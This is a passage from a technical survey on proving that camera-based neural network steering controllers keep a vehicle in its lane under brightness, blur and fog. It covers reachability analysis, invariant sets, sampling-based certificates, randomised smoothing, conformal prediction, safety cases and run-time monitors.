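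Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, proved a closed-loop property under blur and contrast changes for "mountain car", a simple benchmark in which an underpowered car has to gather momentum to climb a hill. The car moves back and forth along a fixed track, so there is no lane to leave. The controller estimates the car's position from an image of 20 by 30 pixels and receives its exact speed. The researchers also tested a small racing car, but it navigates by laser scanner instead of a camera.

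An engineer could fill the gap with existing methods. Ghalan and colleagues have published their networks, code and captured frames, and the blur blend described earlier has the same form as their fog blend. The engineer would blur each clear frame at full resolution, shrink both versions to the network's input size, and bound the steering for every blur strength between them. The tolerance calculation would stay the same, though it should preferably use short stretches instead of the route average and include the clear-condition error. The engineer would then need to run laps with blurred images to check whether T = 1.85 seconds suits blur.

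The speed of those laps would matter more for blur than for fog, because driving faster lengthens the blur from forward motion as well as shrinking the steering tolerance. With the example camera and a 10-millisecond exposure, a road point 5 m ahead smears over about 1.6 pixels at 20 mph and 5.6 pixels at 70 mph. The smear at 70 mph is 3.5 times as long, and if T stays constant, the steering tolerance is about a twelfth as large. A successful proof at 20 mph would therefore be weak evidence about the same car on a motorway.

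## Proving that the car stays in its lane over time

Reachability analysis calculates every state the car could get into, one control step after another. It therefore covers the images the car would record after a disturbance pushed it off its route, which the per-frame bounds described so far do not.

### The reachability loop

The calculation starts from a set of states, which here are offsets from the lane's centre and headings relative to the lane. Each control step has four parts:

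1. Bound the images that the camera could record from any state in the set, under every allowed disturbance.
2. Bound the network's steering commands for those images.
3. Use the vehicle model to calculate every state the car could be in at the next control step.
4. Check that all these states are inside the lane, then repeat from the new set.

As an example, take a car that moves forward 2 m between commands. Its offset is y metres and its heading is ψ radians:

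y′ = y + 2ψ

ψ′ = ψ + u

u = −0.05y − 0.7ψ + w.

Here u is the change in heading that the steering causes in one step. The terms in y and ψ steer the car back to the centre, and w is the error that disturbed images cause. Suppose w always stays between −0.01 and 0.01, and the car starts within 0.1 m of the centre with a heading of at most 0.01 radians either way.

The simplest calculation keeps a separate range for each quantity. In the first step, u lies within ±0.022, so the new heading lies within ±(0.01 + 0.022) = ±0.032. But a car pointing left gets a command to turn right, so these extremes can't occur together, and the true range is only ±0.018. The second step loses more precision because it combines the largest offset with the largest outward heading, although no car has both.

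| Calculation | Largest heading after one step | Largest offset after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ranges throughout | 0.032 | 0.184 m |
| Exact within each step, separate ranges between steps | 0.018 | 0.156 m |
| Exact over both steps | 0.018 | 0.136 m |

The excess grows quickly. After five steps, separate ranges allow an offset of 1.13 m, more than the simulated Tesla's lane budget of 0.668 m, even though the car never actually gets more than 0.2 m from the centre.

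### Invariant sets

No finite number of steps can prove that "never". An invariant set can, because every state in it leads to another state in it. For the example car, one such set contains the states with

|y| ≤ 0.2 and |ψ + 0.1y| ≤ 0.02.

Writing z for ψ + 0.1y turns the equations into

y′ = 0.8y + 2z

z′ = 0.5z + w.

The next offset is therefore at most 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2, and the next z is at most 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. A car that starts in the set is still in it after one step, and so after any number of steps. The set contains all the starting states in the example.

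The set of offsets and headings has slanted sides because a car at its outer edge must already be heading inwards. A rectangular set would include a car at the largest offset that is still heading outwards, and that car would leave the set in the next step.

The set grows in proportion to the steering error. An error of up to 0.02 gives a largest offset of 0.4 m, and the lane budget allows an error of up to 0.0334. This limit applies at every step, so errors in different places can't cancel, as they can in the route average of Ghalan and colleagues. It also needs no assumption about how long an error lasts. However, the limit on w must hold for the images from every state in the set, and nobody has an exact formula for what a camera will record from each state.

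### A generator in place of the camera

In 2021, Katz, Corso and colleagues proposed one substitute in *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. They trained a generative model to produce a camera image from a vehicle's state, with latent variables for everything else that affects the image. As in SEVIN, a verifier can then treat the generator and controller as one network and bound its output. But SEVIN's latent variables don't specify where the car is, so SEVIN can't follow the car from one step to the next.

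The test case was an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2025) repeated and tightened the analysis. The speed and control rate match those in the taxiway search described earlier, and the aircraft starts up to 10 m from the centreline with a heading error of up to 10 degrees. Two latent variables represent changes in the surroundings.

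The original method divides the states into a grid of 128 by 128 cells, each about 17 cm by 0.47 degrees. For every cell the aircraft could be in, the method calculates a range of next states and marks all the cells that the range touches. When another step doesn't change the set of marked cells, the set is invariant. Rounding up to whole cells and calculating the steering range separately from the state both loosen the result.

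Cai and colleagues reduced both kinds of looseness by tracking how the steering depends on the state and by analysing two control steps as one network. All versions proved that the aircraft settles near the centreline, but the final set shrank from 661 cells to 240.

Rounding can also make a proof fail completely. In a second case, a car brakes for a stopped vehicle, and the grid cells are 60 cm long. At 0.3 m/s, the car moves 1.5 cm in a control step of 0.05 seconds, but the calculation assumes it could enter the next cell at every step until it hits the obstacle. When the researchers analysed one step at a time, they could not prove any of the 10,000 cells safe. With three steps at a time, they proved 2,669 safe. Simulations found collisions from another 3,463, and the remaining 3,868 were undecided.

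Cutting the control rate from 20 to five commands a second left only 3.5% of cells undecided, although the car braked slightly worse. A lane-keeping controller that steers 20 or 30 times a second would have the same difficulty, because the car's offset changes very little between commands.

Both studies assume the connection to real images. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that safety with the generator doesn't guarantee safety in the real world.

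### A simplified perception model fitted to data

Hsieh, Li and colleagues studied lane keeping in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (2022). Their simulated electric car drives at 2.8 m/s on a straight road with lanes 4 m wide. LaneNet, a published lane-detection network, finds the lane markings in images of 512 by 256 pixels, and other software uses them to estimate the car's offset and heading for a conventional steering controller.

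LaneNet is too large for the available verifiers, so the researchers replaced it with a simple model of its errors. They divided the range of offsets up to 1.2 m and headings up to 15 degrees into as many as 160 parts. For each part, they fitted a linear formula that predicts LaneNet's typical estimate from the true offset and heading. They then calculated how far an estimate could stray from this formula without increasing the car's tracking error, which combines its offset and heading. If every estimate stays within that distance, the tracking error provably never grows, which a software-checking tool confirmed for the controller's C code.

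The researchers measured how often LaneNet's estimates stay within that distance. They used at least 300 simulated images for each part, showing roads with two, four or six lanes by day and at dawn. With the finest division, more than 90% of the estimates in several parts were within that distance. With 300 images, the true share is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured share, with 90% confidence.

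Even if 90% of the estimates are good, about one per second would fall outside the proof, because the controller acts ten times a second. If the errors were independent, the chance of 30 good estimates in a row would be about 4%. A bad estimate doesn't necessarily make the car leave its lane, but the proof no longer covers where the car goes. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading the share of good estimates as a probability of safety.

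The share was close to zero near the lane's centre because a perfectly centred car has no tracking error, so any mistake increases the error. When the researchers instead required only that the tracking error stay below a fixed limit, this problem disappeared, but the share remained low where the car was far from the centre and pointed away from it.

Their definition of leaving the lane is also lenient. The car counts as unsafe only when the centre of its front axle is more than 2 m from the centre of the lane, by which point half the car is over the line.

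### Probabilities estimated from test images

In *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues calculate the probability of failure instead of trying to rule it out. They analyse TaxiNet, a 24-layer Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from 360-by-200-pixel images. Failure means that the aircraft gets more than 8 m from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

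They sort the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three, then count how often TaxiNet confuses one band with another on 11,108 test images. For heading, the counts give these probabilities:

| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

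The paper numbers the bands, and "left" here means a negative angle. At each step, a random draw from the matching row replaces the camera and the network. Software called a probabilistic model checker then combines these draws with the controller and a simple model of the aircraft's movement to calculate the probability that the aircraft ever fails. The size of the network doesn't matter, because the analysis uses only its error counts. Since these counts come from a limited sample, the researchers also calculate confidence intervals.

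The result holds only if the test images are representative and conditions don't change. This restriction is serious for brightness, because brightness tends to persist. Suppose that one image in ten is dark and that the network misreads every dark image. If the images are drawn independently, the probability of three errors in a row is 0.1%. If the light stays the same for the whole run, the probability is 10%.

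The same problem affects the study's run-time guard, which checks the network's internal values and rejects suspicious images. The guard accepts 82.1% of the test images. After a rejection, the system takes another picture, and after too many rejections in a row, it stops the aircraft or takes other safe action. Under the model's assumptions, the probability of three rejections in a row is about 0.6%, but a low sun could cause far more than three.

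### Geometric bounds on the images

In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) split a scene into its objects, calculate how each object moves in the picture as the state changes, and bound every pixel of the combined image. They then use bound propagation through the controller and the equations of motion to compute sets that provably contain every state the simulated system can reach. This method proves the link between state and image without using learned generators or error statistics.

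However, the scenes are much simpler than a road. The three systems, a pole balanced on a cart, a pendulum and a two-part swinging arm, are standard control exercises. Their controllers are six-layer networks that take colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. The sets stayed useful for several steps but became looser over time. For the swinging arm, they loosened fastest at the highest resolution, and bounding the images for one step took 26 seconds.

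The disturbance is uncertainty about the starting state. The formulas include terms for brightness and contrast, but the researchers used only the movement terms. For a flat road, the homography formulas described earlier could describe how the lane markings move. Kerbs, other cars and shadows would each need their own description.

### Lane following in CARLA

*Towards Verified Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Lane-Following* (Ma, 2024), a master's thesis at Washington University in St. Louis, extends the generator approach to lane following. The system combines a learned lane detector with a controller trained by trial and error in CARLA. Ma then added certified training and an architecture with several controllers. According to the abstract, using several controllers gives stronger safety guarantees, but the abstract includes no figures for that gain or for the gain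 from certified training. Using several controllers could plausibly help because each one needs a proof only for the states it handles.

In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) give more detail on training for closed-loop proofs. They start with a controller that already drives well and continue its training with a penalty based on the computed limits on the car's future offsets. They gradually increase the number of steps covered and train more often on starting states that are hard to verify. In CARLA and on a one-tenth-scale car, this produced higher proven probabilities of staying in lane than three existing methods for training safe controllers.

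The proof covers a limited number of steps. For each of 2,000 randomly chosen starting states, the verifier checks whether the car stays in its lane for every value of the generator's ten latent variables. The share of starting states that pass gives a lower limit, with 95% confidence, on the probability that a randomly chosen starting state would pass. Even if all 2,000 passed, this limit would be about 97%.

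The proof also assumes that for every real image, some setting of the latent variables produces an image within a distance ε of it. Ma and colleagues tested this by searching for the best match to each test image, and the average error fell as they added latent variables. As with SEVIN's similar assumption, the worst match matters more than the average. The main paper gives no value of ε for its proofs.

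The images are greyscale and only 8 by 16 pixels. The researchers count any offset up to 1.0 m as staying in the lane, which is much farther than the simulated Tesla can drift without leaving it.

### Errors from which the car can recover

All these proofs would be easier if they allowed perception to be wrong occasionally. In the numerical example, suppose that one image causes a steering error of 0.05, five times the usual limit, when the car is at the worst corner of its invariant set. The offset peaks at 0.30 m three steps later, and then the car returns towards its usual range. Five such images in a row raise the peak to 0.66 m, just inside the lane budget, and a sixth raises it to 0.72 m, which is outside the budget.

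Mitra and colleagues describe a method that finds which sequences of errors are harmless. It first assumes that the network could produce any estimate at any time, then derives all the sequences of estimates that keep the vehicle safe. A wrong estimate is therefore acceptable if the vehicle can still recover from it. The engineer can use these sequences as a requirement for training the network or as a monitor while the vehicle runs. The monitor has to work from the network's estimates alone, since the true state is unknown during operation.

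Allowing brief errors helps more with blur from a single bump than with darkness. At 2 m per step, five images cover 10 m of road, and the shade under a wide bridge can be longer than that.

### Adding brightness and blur

None of these lane-keeping or taxiing proofs covers a stated range of brightness or blur strengths:

| Study | Link from state to image | Brightness | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|
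| Cai and colleagues | Assumed | No stated range | Not included |
| Hsieh and colleagues | Measured | Day and dawn only | Not included |
| Păsăreanu and colleagues | Measured, and assumed to stay the same | As it occurs in the test images | As it occurs in the test images |
| Estornell and colleagues | Proved for simulated scenes | In the formulas, but not used | Not included |
| Ma and colleagues | Assumed, with a test on sample images | No stated range | Not included |

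The mountain-car proof from the previous section does include blur and contrast changes. For aircraft landing, Mitra and colleagues report a search for safe ranges of ambient light and sun angle. The search starts with a wide range of conditions and narrows it until the fitted perception model matches the data and passes the safety proof. The same method could find a safe brightness range for lane keeping, although its link to real images would again be measured.

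With a generator, the most direct way to add brightness changes is to place the brightness layer from earlier sections between the generator and the controller. This gives the verifier one or two more unknowns at each step. Splitting the brightness range into 16 pieces would turn the taxiway grid's 16,384 cells into 262,144 problems. The engineer also has to decide how much brightness may change between steps, as with the fog strengths along the arterial road.

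Blur depends on the car's motion, so the state would have to include how fast the car is turning. In an image only 16 pixels wide, the 5.4-pixel smear calculated earlier would shrink to about 0.13 pixels, so a proof at that resolution would be of little use for judging a controller that uses higher-resolution images.

An engineer can also first bound the disturbance's effect on the network, then use that bound in a separate proof about the vehicle. *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems* proposes this combination in general terms. In the numerical example, the car stays in its lane if the total steering error is at most 0.0334. If tests on clean images found errors of up to 0.015, that would leave about 0.018 for brightness and blur together. The engineer would have to show that both limits hold for every offset and heading in the invariant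 set, including positions near the lane's edge.

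## Certificates based on sampling

Bound propagation requires the network's weights and architecture, as Ghalan and colleagues point out, and an engineer who buys a controller from a supplier may get neither. Even if the engineer has both, the network may be too large for a verifier. For sampling, the engineer only needs to run the controller on chosen images or in a simulator. But the result is a statement about probability, and it depends on how the engineer drew the samples.

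### Runs without a failure

Suppose that a controller fails on any one run with an unknown probability p, and that the runs are independent. The probability of n clean runs is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineer can rule out every p that would have made such a record less than 5% likely. The largest p that remains satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Clean runs | Bound on failure probability, 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
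|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 78% |
| 10 | 26% | 37% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.15% |

Three clean laps show very little, since it takes 299 to bring the 95% upper bound on the failure probability below 1%. For large n, the bound after n clean laps is close to 3/n. The confidence level describes the test rather than the controller, in that a controller whose true failure probability is above the bound would complete all n laps cleanly less than 5% of the time.

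The engineer has to choose the number of laps, n, in advance. Someone who keeps driving until 299 laps in a row are clean will eventually succeed, even with a controller that fails on 2% of laps. If one lap in the planned set fails, a 1% bound requires 473 laps instead of 299. Retraining the network after a failure resets the count, because the result is a different controller.

For rare events, the required test distance becomes impractical. Ghalan and colleagues cite an estimate that, on an interstate with one fatal accident per 662 million km, demonstrating an improvement would take about 6.62 billion test kilometres. By the formula above, even showing that a car is no worse than that rate would take about 2 billion km without a fatal accident.

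### Why repeated laps may count as one

Ghalan and colleagues drove each test case three times, after making the CARLA simulator as repeatable as they could. They fixed its time step, made each steering command take effect on the tick that issued it, and switched off the background loading of texture detail. In a perfectly repeatable simulator, every lap of a test case would be identical, so 300 laps would give no more information about the failure probability than one. The researchers used the repeats to find errors in their test procedure, for which repeatability is an advantage, and did not calculate a failure probability from them.

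For runs to be independent, each needs newly drawn random conditions, such as the starting offset, heading, place on the route and disturbance strength. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) makes its runs independent by giving each one a random starting state and a random sequence of disturbances. The frames within one lap are not independent runs, because each frame depends on the steering before it.

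### Estimating the probability when some runs fail

Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, use a formula that works for any number of failures. To estimate a probability to within θ, with a chance of at most γ of missing by more, they need

n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

runs. A margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence takes 738 runs, and a margin of 0.01 takes 18,445.

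They tested modified PilotNet networks in CARLA, with greyscale images of 64 by 48 pixels. The last layers were Bayesian, which means that each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. The car started about 10 m before a roundabout and had to take the first exit without crossing set boundaries. All the training images came from clear weather at noon, but the test runs included other weather. The researchers compared three ways of approximating the distribution of the weights:

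| Method | Estimated probability of a safe run, all weathers |
|---|---|
| Variational inference | 0.91 ± 0.05 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.766 ± 0.05 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.58 ± 0.05 |

The paper doesn't state the number of runs or the confidence level behind these margins.

The dropout network's overall score depends heavily on the mix of weather chosen for the test, as well as on the network itself. It was the only network with a perfect score in the training weather, but including rain lowered its overall score from 0.87 to 0.58. For the score to fall that far, at least a third of the runs must have been in rain. If the network failed on all of those runs, it would score about 0.78 in a place where it rains on a tenth of drives.

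*Verifying robustness of neural networks in vision-based end-to-end autonomous driving* (Bernardeschi, Lami and colleagues, 2025) uses sampling to give probabilistic guarantees on a driving network's behaviour under imperceptible image changes. Ghalan and colleagues note that these guarantees do not cover large physical changes, such as an overall drop in light. *QuantiVA* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2025) also uses sampling. It builds a simpler model that imitates a complete driving system in one traffic scenario, then proves safety properties of that model. These properties hold for the original system with a probabilistic guarantee.

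### Sampling the disturbed versions of one frame

An engineer can also sample disturbance strengths at random for a single frame and record the lowest and highest steering outputs. By Wilks's result, 473 samples are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that at least 99% of strengths from the same distribution give an output between those two values. A larger network may take longer to run, but it doesn't require more samples.

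Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) point out in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-Based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* that this result doesn't limit how far the remaining 1% of outputs can fall outside the range. For steering, those outputs could be slightly outside it or at full lock. They use extreme value theory, the statistics of largest and smallest values, to add limits on the size of the error.

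A hybrid method uses sampled ranges for the units inside a network to tighten bound propagation. At 99% confidence or more, it certified independent pixel changes up to 3.62 times as large as strict worst-case methods could. It still requires the network's weights, and it would probably help less for brightness alone, where splitting the brightness range already gives tight bounds.

### Randomised smoothing

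Randomised smoothing replaces the network with a predictor built from it. For a classifier, this predictor applies many random disturbances to the image, runs the original network on each result and returns the most common label. *TSS* (transformation-specific smoothing; Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) randomly changes properties such as brightness, contrast and blur instead of adding noise to each pixel.

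For brightness, the predictor adds random shifts from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the camera image is already brighter by b, the effect is the same as moving the centre of that distribution by b. For a small b the old and new distributions overlap almost completely, so the votes can't change much. Suppose the leading label gets at least a share p_A of the votes and every other label gets at most p_B. The smoothed label provably stays the same as long as

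|b| < (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.3 and shares of 90% and 10%, the label is safe for every shift smaller than 0.38. No strength falls between the samples, because the argument covers the whole interval. The samples serve only to estimate the vote shares, which is where the confidence level comes in.

The argument requires that two changes in a row equal a single change of the same kind. Brightness shifts meet this condition only when no values are clipped, and the formula in TSS does not include clipping. For example, a road-line value of 0.70 raised by 0.4 is clipped to the maximum of 1.00, and lowering it by 0.4 then gives 0.60 instead of 0.70.

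Gaussian blur also satisfies the requirement, but motion blur doesn't. Applying a three-pixel smear twice gives weights of 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9, whereas a single five-pixel smear has five equal weights. A certificate for Gaussian blur therefore doesn't guarantee anything about motion blur.

Li and colleagues used another method for changes like this, applying it to rotation and scaling. They smooth with independent pixel noise, certify a small ball around the image at each of many sampled strengths, and prove that the balls cover the images at all strengths in between. They didn't certify motion blur, but the method should suit the blur blend described earlier. If the sampled strengths are w apart, no blended image is farther than (w/2)·‖k∗x − x‖ from a sampled one, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the summed squared pixel differences.

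For each certificate for brightness, contrast or Gaussian blur, they used 100,000 samples and allowed a 0.1% chance of error. The table gives the share of 500 ImageNet photographs that kept the correct label:

| Change | Smoothed, certified | Smoothed, under attack | Ordinary network, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness shift up to ±0.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Same shift, with contrast ±40% | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
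| Gaussian blur, standard deviation up to 6 pixels | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |

The attacks search for the most harmful strength. For brightness, the certified figure is only a few points below the 74.4% of undisturbed photographs that the ordinary network labelled correctly, and it holds over a range that would cover many lighting changes. Part of the gain comes from training the networks inside the smoothed predictors on disturbed images.

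These certificates apply to the smoothed predictor. The original network may still fail at some strengths of brightness change or blur, so the guarantee holds only if the car computes the smoothed predictor's vote for each frame. At 30 frames a second, 100,000 samples per frame would require three million network runs per second. Using 100 samples would reduce this to 3,000, but the car's vote could then differ from the ideal vote that the certificate describes.

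### Smoothing a steering command

Steering commands have no labels to vote on, so Michelmore and colleagues sorted them into steps of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. On the 70-degree scale used earlier, one step is 7 degrees, far more than the steering tolerance at 20 mph. Narrower steps would split the votes among neighbouring commands and shrink the certified range.

Averaging the commands gives a continuous output, but the guarantee is weak. If commands can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, a brightness shift of b can change the average by at most

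2 · [2Φ(|b|/(2σ)) − 1].

For b = 0.2 and σ = 0.3, this is 0.52, or 37 degrees. Reducing it to the tolerance of 0.84 degrees would require b below 0.0045, which is just over one step on the 0-to-255 scale of an image file.

The median works better because its limits depend on the commands the network gives. With the same b and σ, the median after the shift must lie between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the commands before the shift. If the middle half of the sampled commands lies within 0.84 degrees of the median, the smoothed steering stays within tolerance for every shift up to 0.2.

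Combining commands can also create a new hazard. Michelmore and colleagues give the example of a network that is equally likely to steer left or right around an obstacle, so the average command sends the car straight into it.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a limit for the next one. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, set out the basic rule. Sort N past errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position

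⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The next error stays at or below that value with probability at least 1 − α. The rule requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, so the new one is equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1.

For lane keeping, the error could be the largest cross-track error in a run. After 99 random runs, the 95th smallest value is a limit that holds for the next run with a probability of at least 95%. A 95% limit requires at least 19 runs. With three, the best guarantee is a probability of at least 75% that the next run's error will be no larger than the worst of the three. These probabilities are averages over all the sets of past runs the engineer might have collected, so they are weaker than a statement with 95% confidence about one controller's failure rate.

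Individual time steps aren't exchangeable, because each depends on the last. One remedy is to set a separate limit for each step and divide α among the steps. For 100 steps and an overall α of 5%, each step gets 0.05%, which requires at least 1,999 runs and produces wide limits. Geng and colleagues observe that perception error often depends more on the vehicle's state than on time, such as when high speed blurs the image. They divide the states into regions, give each region its own error limit, and use these limits in reachability analysis. This produced much smaller reachable sets than a method with time-based limits for the image-based mountain car and for a small racing car guided by laser scanner, though neither case tests camera-based lane keeping.

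*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) applies the idea while the vehicle is moving. It predicts from recent images how likely an image-controlled vehicle is to stay safe, and uses conformal prediction to calibrate the forecast. The method needs no model of the vehicle or the camera, so it suits closed systems. The paper warns that changing conditions can make such risk estimates unreliable. Limits calibrated in daylight have no guarantee at dusk, because the dusk runs are not exchangeable with the daylight runs.

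### A narrow band of bad strengths

Suppose that a controller fails only when the disturbance strength s lies in a band of width 0.01, somewhere between 0 and 1. Each uniform random sample has a 99% chance of missing the band, so 100 samples all miss it with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

An engineer who stops there has a 37% chance of seeing no failure at all. With 299 samples, the chance falls to 5%. In this one-dimensional case, testing 101 evenly spaced strengths would be certain to hit the band, but a band a tenth as wide could lie between them. A sound bound over the whole range can't miss a band, however narrow. This matters because Ghalan and colleagues calculated failures at intermediate strengths.

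The sampling bound is correct here. After 100 samples without a failure, it allows a failure probability of up to 3%, and the true value is 1%. But the 1% is calculated by treating every strength as equally likely. If fog stays at a strength inside the band for an hour, the car will fail on every run in that hour.

*Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* objects instead that probabilistic certificates are inadequate for safety-critical uses because some of them will be false. More samples can largely fix that, though they can't correct a sampling distribution that doesn't match real driving conditions. Bounding the failure rate at 1% takes 299 runs without a failure for 95% confidence and 917 for 99.99%.

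If the weights are available, an engineer can reduce this dependence by sampling only what a formula can't describe. Ma and colleagues, for example, sample only the starting states. If all 2,000 states passed, their lower limit would rise from about 97% to 99.85% under the formula for clean runs. For brightness, the engineer could draw 299 frames at random from the operational design domain and prove a steering bound on each for every strength in the range. If all 299 proofs succeed, the engineer can be 95% confident that at least 99% of frames in the domain meet the bound at every strength, including any narrow band.

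## Using a certificate in a safety case and on the road

A proven steering bound becomes useful when an engineer uses it in a safety case. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond et al., 2021) describes such a case as a chain of links that cover the software, the physical surroundings and the machine's operators. Each link needs its own justification, and together the links must imply that the machine is safe. A mathematical proof can justify a link about software, but links about cameras or weather depend on measurement and expert judgement.

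### A sample claim

The highway network that Ghalan and colleagues trained on mixed conditions has a certificate for night driving, and the published details are enough to write out the claim in full:

> The network with the weights in file W steers a Tesla Model 3 at a constant 20 mph around the highway loop of CARLA's Town04 map, stopping before the intersection. The car is 2.164 m wide, with 3.005 m between the axles, and the lane is 3.5 m wide. Every 0.2 seconds, the network receives a 640 by 480 pixel image from a front camera with a 90-degree view, cropped and shrunk to 84 by 28 colour pixels. At each checked position (every eighth control step), the image may be any blend of the clear and night renders, from fully clear to fully night. For every choice of blends, the average change in steering along the route is at most 0.84 degrees. In the kinematic bicycle model, a steady error of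 that size moves the car 0.668 m sideways in 1.85 seconds, which is the entire lane budget.

The claim doesn't say that the car stays in its lane, because an average can hide a large error on one bend. Anyone who wants to draw that conclusion, or to apply the claim to a real car, has to support several assumptions:

| Assumption | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The car runs the verified network | A matching digital fingerprint of the weight file, and a comparison of outputs on the car's own computer |
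| The verifier's calculation is correct | The same result from an independent tool |
| The network steers well on clear images | Laps in clear conditions |
| Real night images resemble the blends | Recordings from the car's camera at several light levels, with the network's steering on each |
| No large error occurs between the checked positions or away from the lane's centre | Bounds at every control step and from off-centre positions |
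| An average within tolerance keeps the car in its lane | Laps at full and intermediate strengths |
| The car responds to steering as the bicycle model predicts | Steering tests on a track at the stated speed |
| Steering errors last no longer than 1.85 seconds | Laps with a deliberate steering bias |

Ghalan and colleagues provide the clear laps, the full-strength laps and the laps with a steering bias, all in the simulator. They also checked at each position that the verifier's frames matched those the network received while driving. The networks and frames are public, so an outsider can repeat the calculation. The largest gap is the lack of a comparison with a real camera.

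### Changes that void the claim

The claim describes one network in one car, and routine engineering changes can invalidate it:

| Change | What the engineer has to redo |
|---|---|
| Retraining | Run the verifier again on the existing frames and repeat the laps |
| Quantisation (storing the network's numbers with fewer digits) | Verify the quantised network itself, then repeat the laps |
| New lens, camera position or crop | Capture new frames, then repeat the proof and the laps |
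| New exposure policy | Measure brightness and blur again, and repeat the proof if the range has changed |
| Higher speed | Recalculate the tolerance and repeat the laps |
| Different steering hardware, tyres or load | Repeat the steering tests |
| Different road type | Capture new frames, then repeat the proof and the laps |

Quantisation can matter even when the network's accuracy barely changes. If the car's computer rounds the steering output to one of 256 evenly spaced values between −1 and 1, rounding alone can move the command by up to 0.0039, about a third of the tolerance of 0.0120. That is enough to void a certificate that was close to its limit.

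A record of accident-free miles has the same weakness, as Jackson and colleagues point out, but is much harder to renew. A company that updates its software every month couldn't repeat millions of miles of driving after each update, but it could repeat a proof that takes a few minutes of computing per test case.

### Standards and vehicle rules

ISO 26262, a standard for functional safety in road vehicles, suits components whose failures engineers can list in advance. A steering network can misread a dark image without any part being broken, so this problem falls under ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. ISO/PAS 8800 extends the safety argument to AI components, and UL 4600 extends it to whole autonomous products. Ghalan and colleagues see a common difficulty in all four, because the end-to-end networks that drive best are the hardest to analyse by listing possible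 failures.

ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers the use of formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. ISO 34503 defines terms for describing operational design domains and treats road type and road geometry as primary attributes, which is a good reason to name both in a claim.

Ghalan and colleagues cite no standard that requires a formal robustness proof, and they say automotive validation has barely begun to adopt formal verification. This suggests that such proofs are not yet routinely required, though a particular standard could still require one. A brightness certificate counts towards approval under UN vehicle regulations, or towards a rating in consumer lane-keeping tests, only if the current regulations or test protocols allow that kind of evidence. An engineer should check the exact clause before claiming compliance.

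### Detecting images outside the covered range

The proof does not show how the network will steer in fog denser than any in the perturbation set. The car therefore needs a monitor, software that estimates the strength of the disturbance and reacts before the disturbance leaves the range covered by the proof.

This is harder on the road than in a simulator because the monitor has no clean copy of the frame for comparison. A dark picture could show fresh asphalt at noon or pale concrete at dusk. The camera's settings help distinguish the two. If the picture stays equally bright while the camera quadruples its exposure time at the same gain, the scene has about a quarter as much light. The exposure time, combined with the car's speed and the camera's rotation, also gives an estimate of blur. Fog and glare may leave these readings almost unchanged, so the monitor also needs to measure the picture's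 contrast.

The monitor has to act early enough for the response to work. Suppose it alerts the driver the moment a steering error of 0.84 degrees begins, and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. At 20 mph, the car will have moved 0.44 m sideways by then, about two thirds of the lane budget, and will still be drifting outwards. An alert triggered by bad steering is therefore almost too late, even if detection is instant.

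The engineer can set the alarm threshold inside the proven range so that the certificate still applies during the warning. If the proof covers fog strengths up to 1 and the fog thickens by 0.05 each second, an alarm at 0.8 gives four seconds of warning. That may be enough for an attentive driver, but Jackson and colleagues consider handover problematic because people become less vigilant while supervising automation.

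If the driver doesn't respond, the car has to slow down by itself while staying in its lane. It needs about three seconds to stop from 20 mph and more than ten from 70 mph if it brakes at 3 metres per second squared. In the same fog, the alarm for a car at 70 mph would have to come at a strength of about 0.48. Slowing also increases the steering tolerance and reduces blur from forward motion, though a slow car on a foggy motorway risks being hit from behind.

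Another sensor can help only if it detects what the camera misses. Radar can measure the distance to a vehicle ahead, but Jackson and colleagues note that software can identify lane lines only visually. A second camera with a shorter exposure might still record the lines in glare or when the first image is blurred, but dense fog would affect both cameras.

A tunnel entrance can darken the picture within a few frames, so no monitor can give several seconds' warning of it. The proven range therefore has to include the sudden changes that the car will meet in normal use.

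### False and missed alarms

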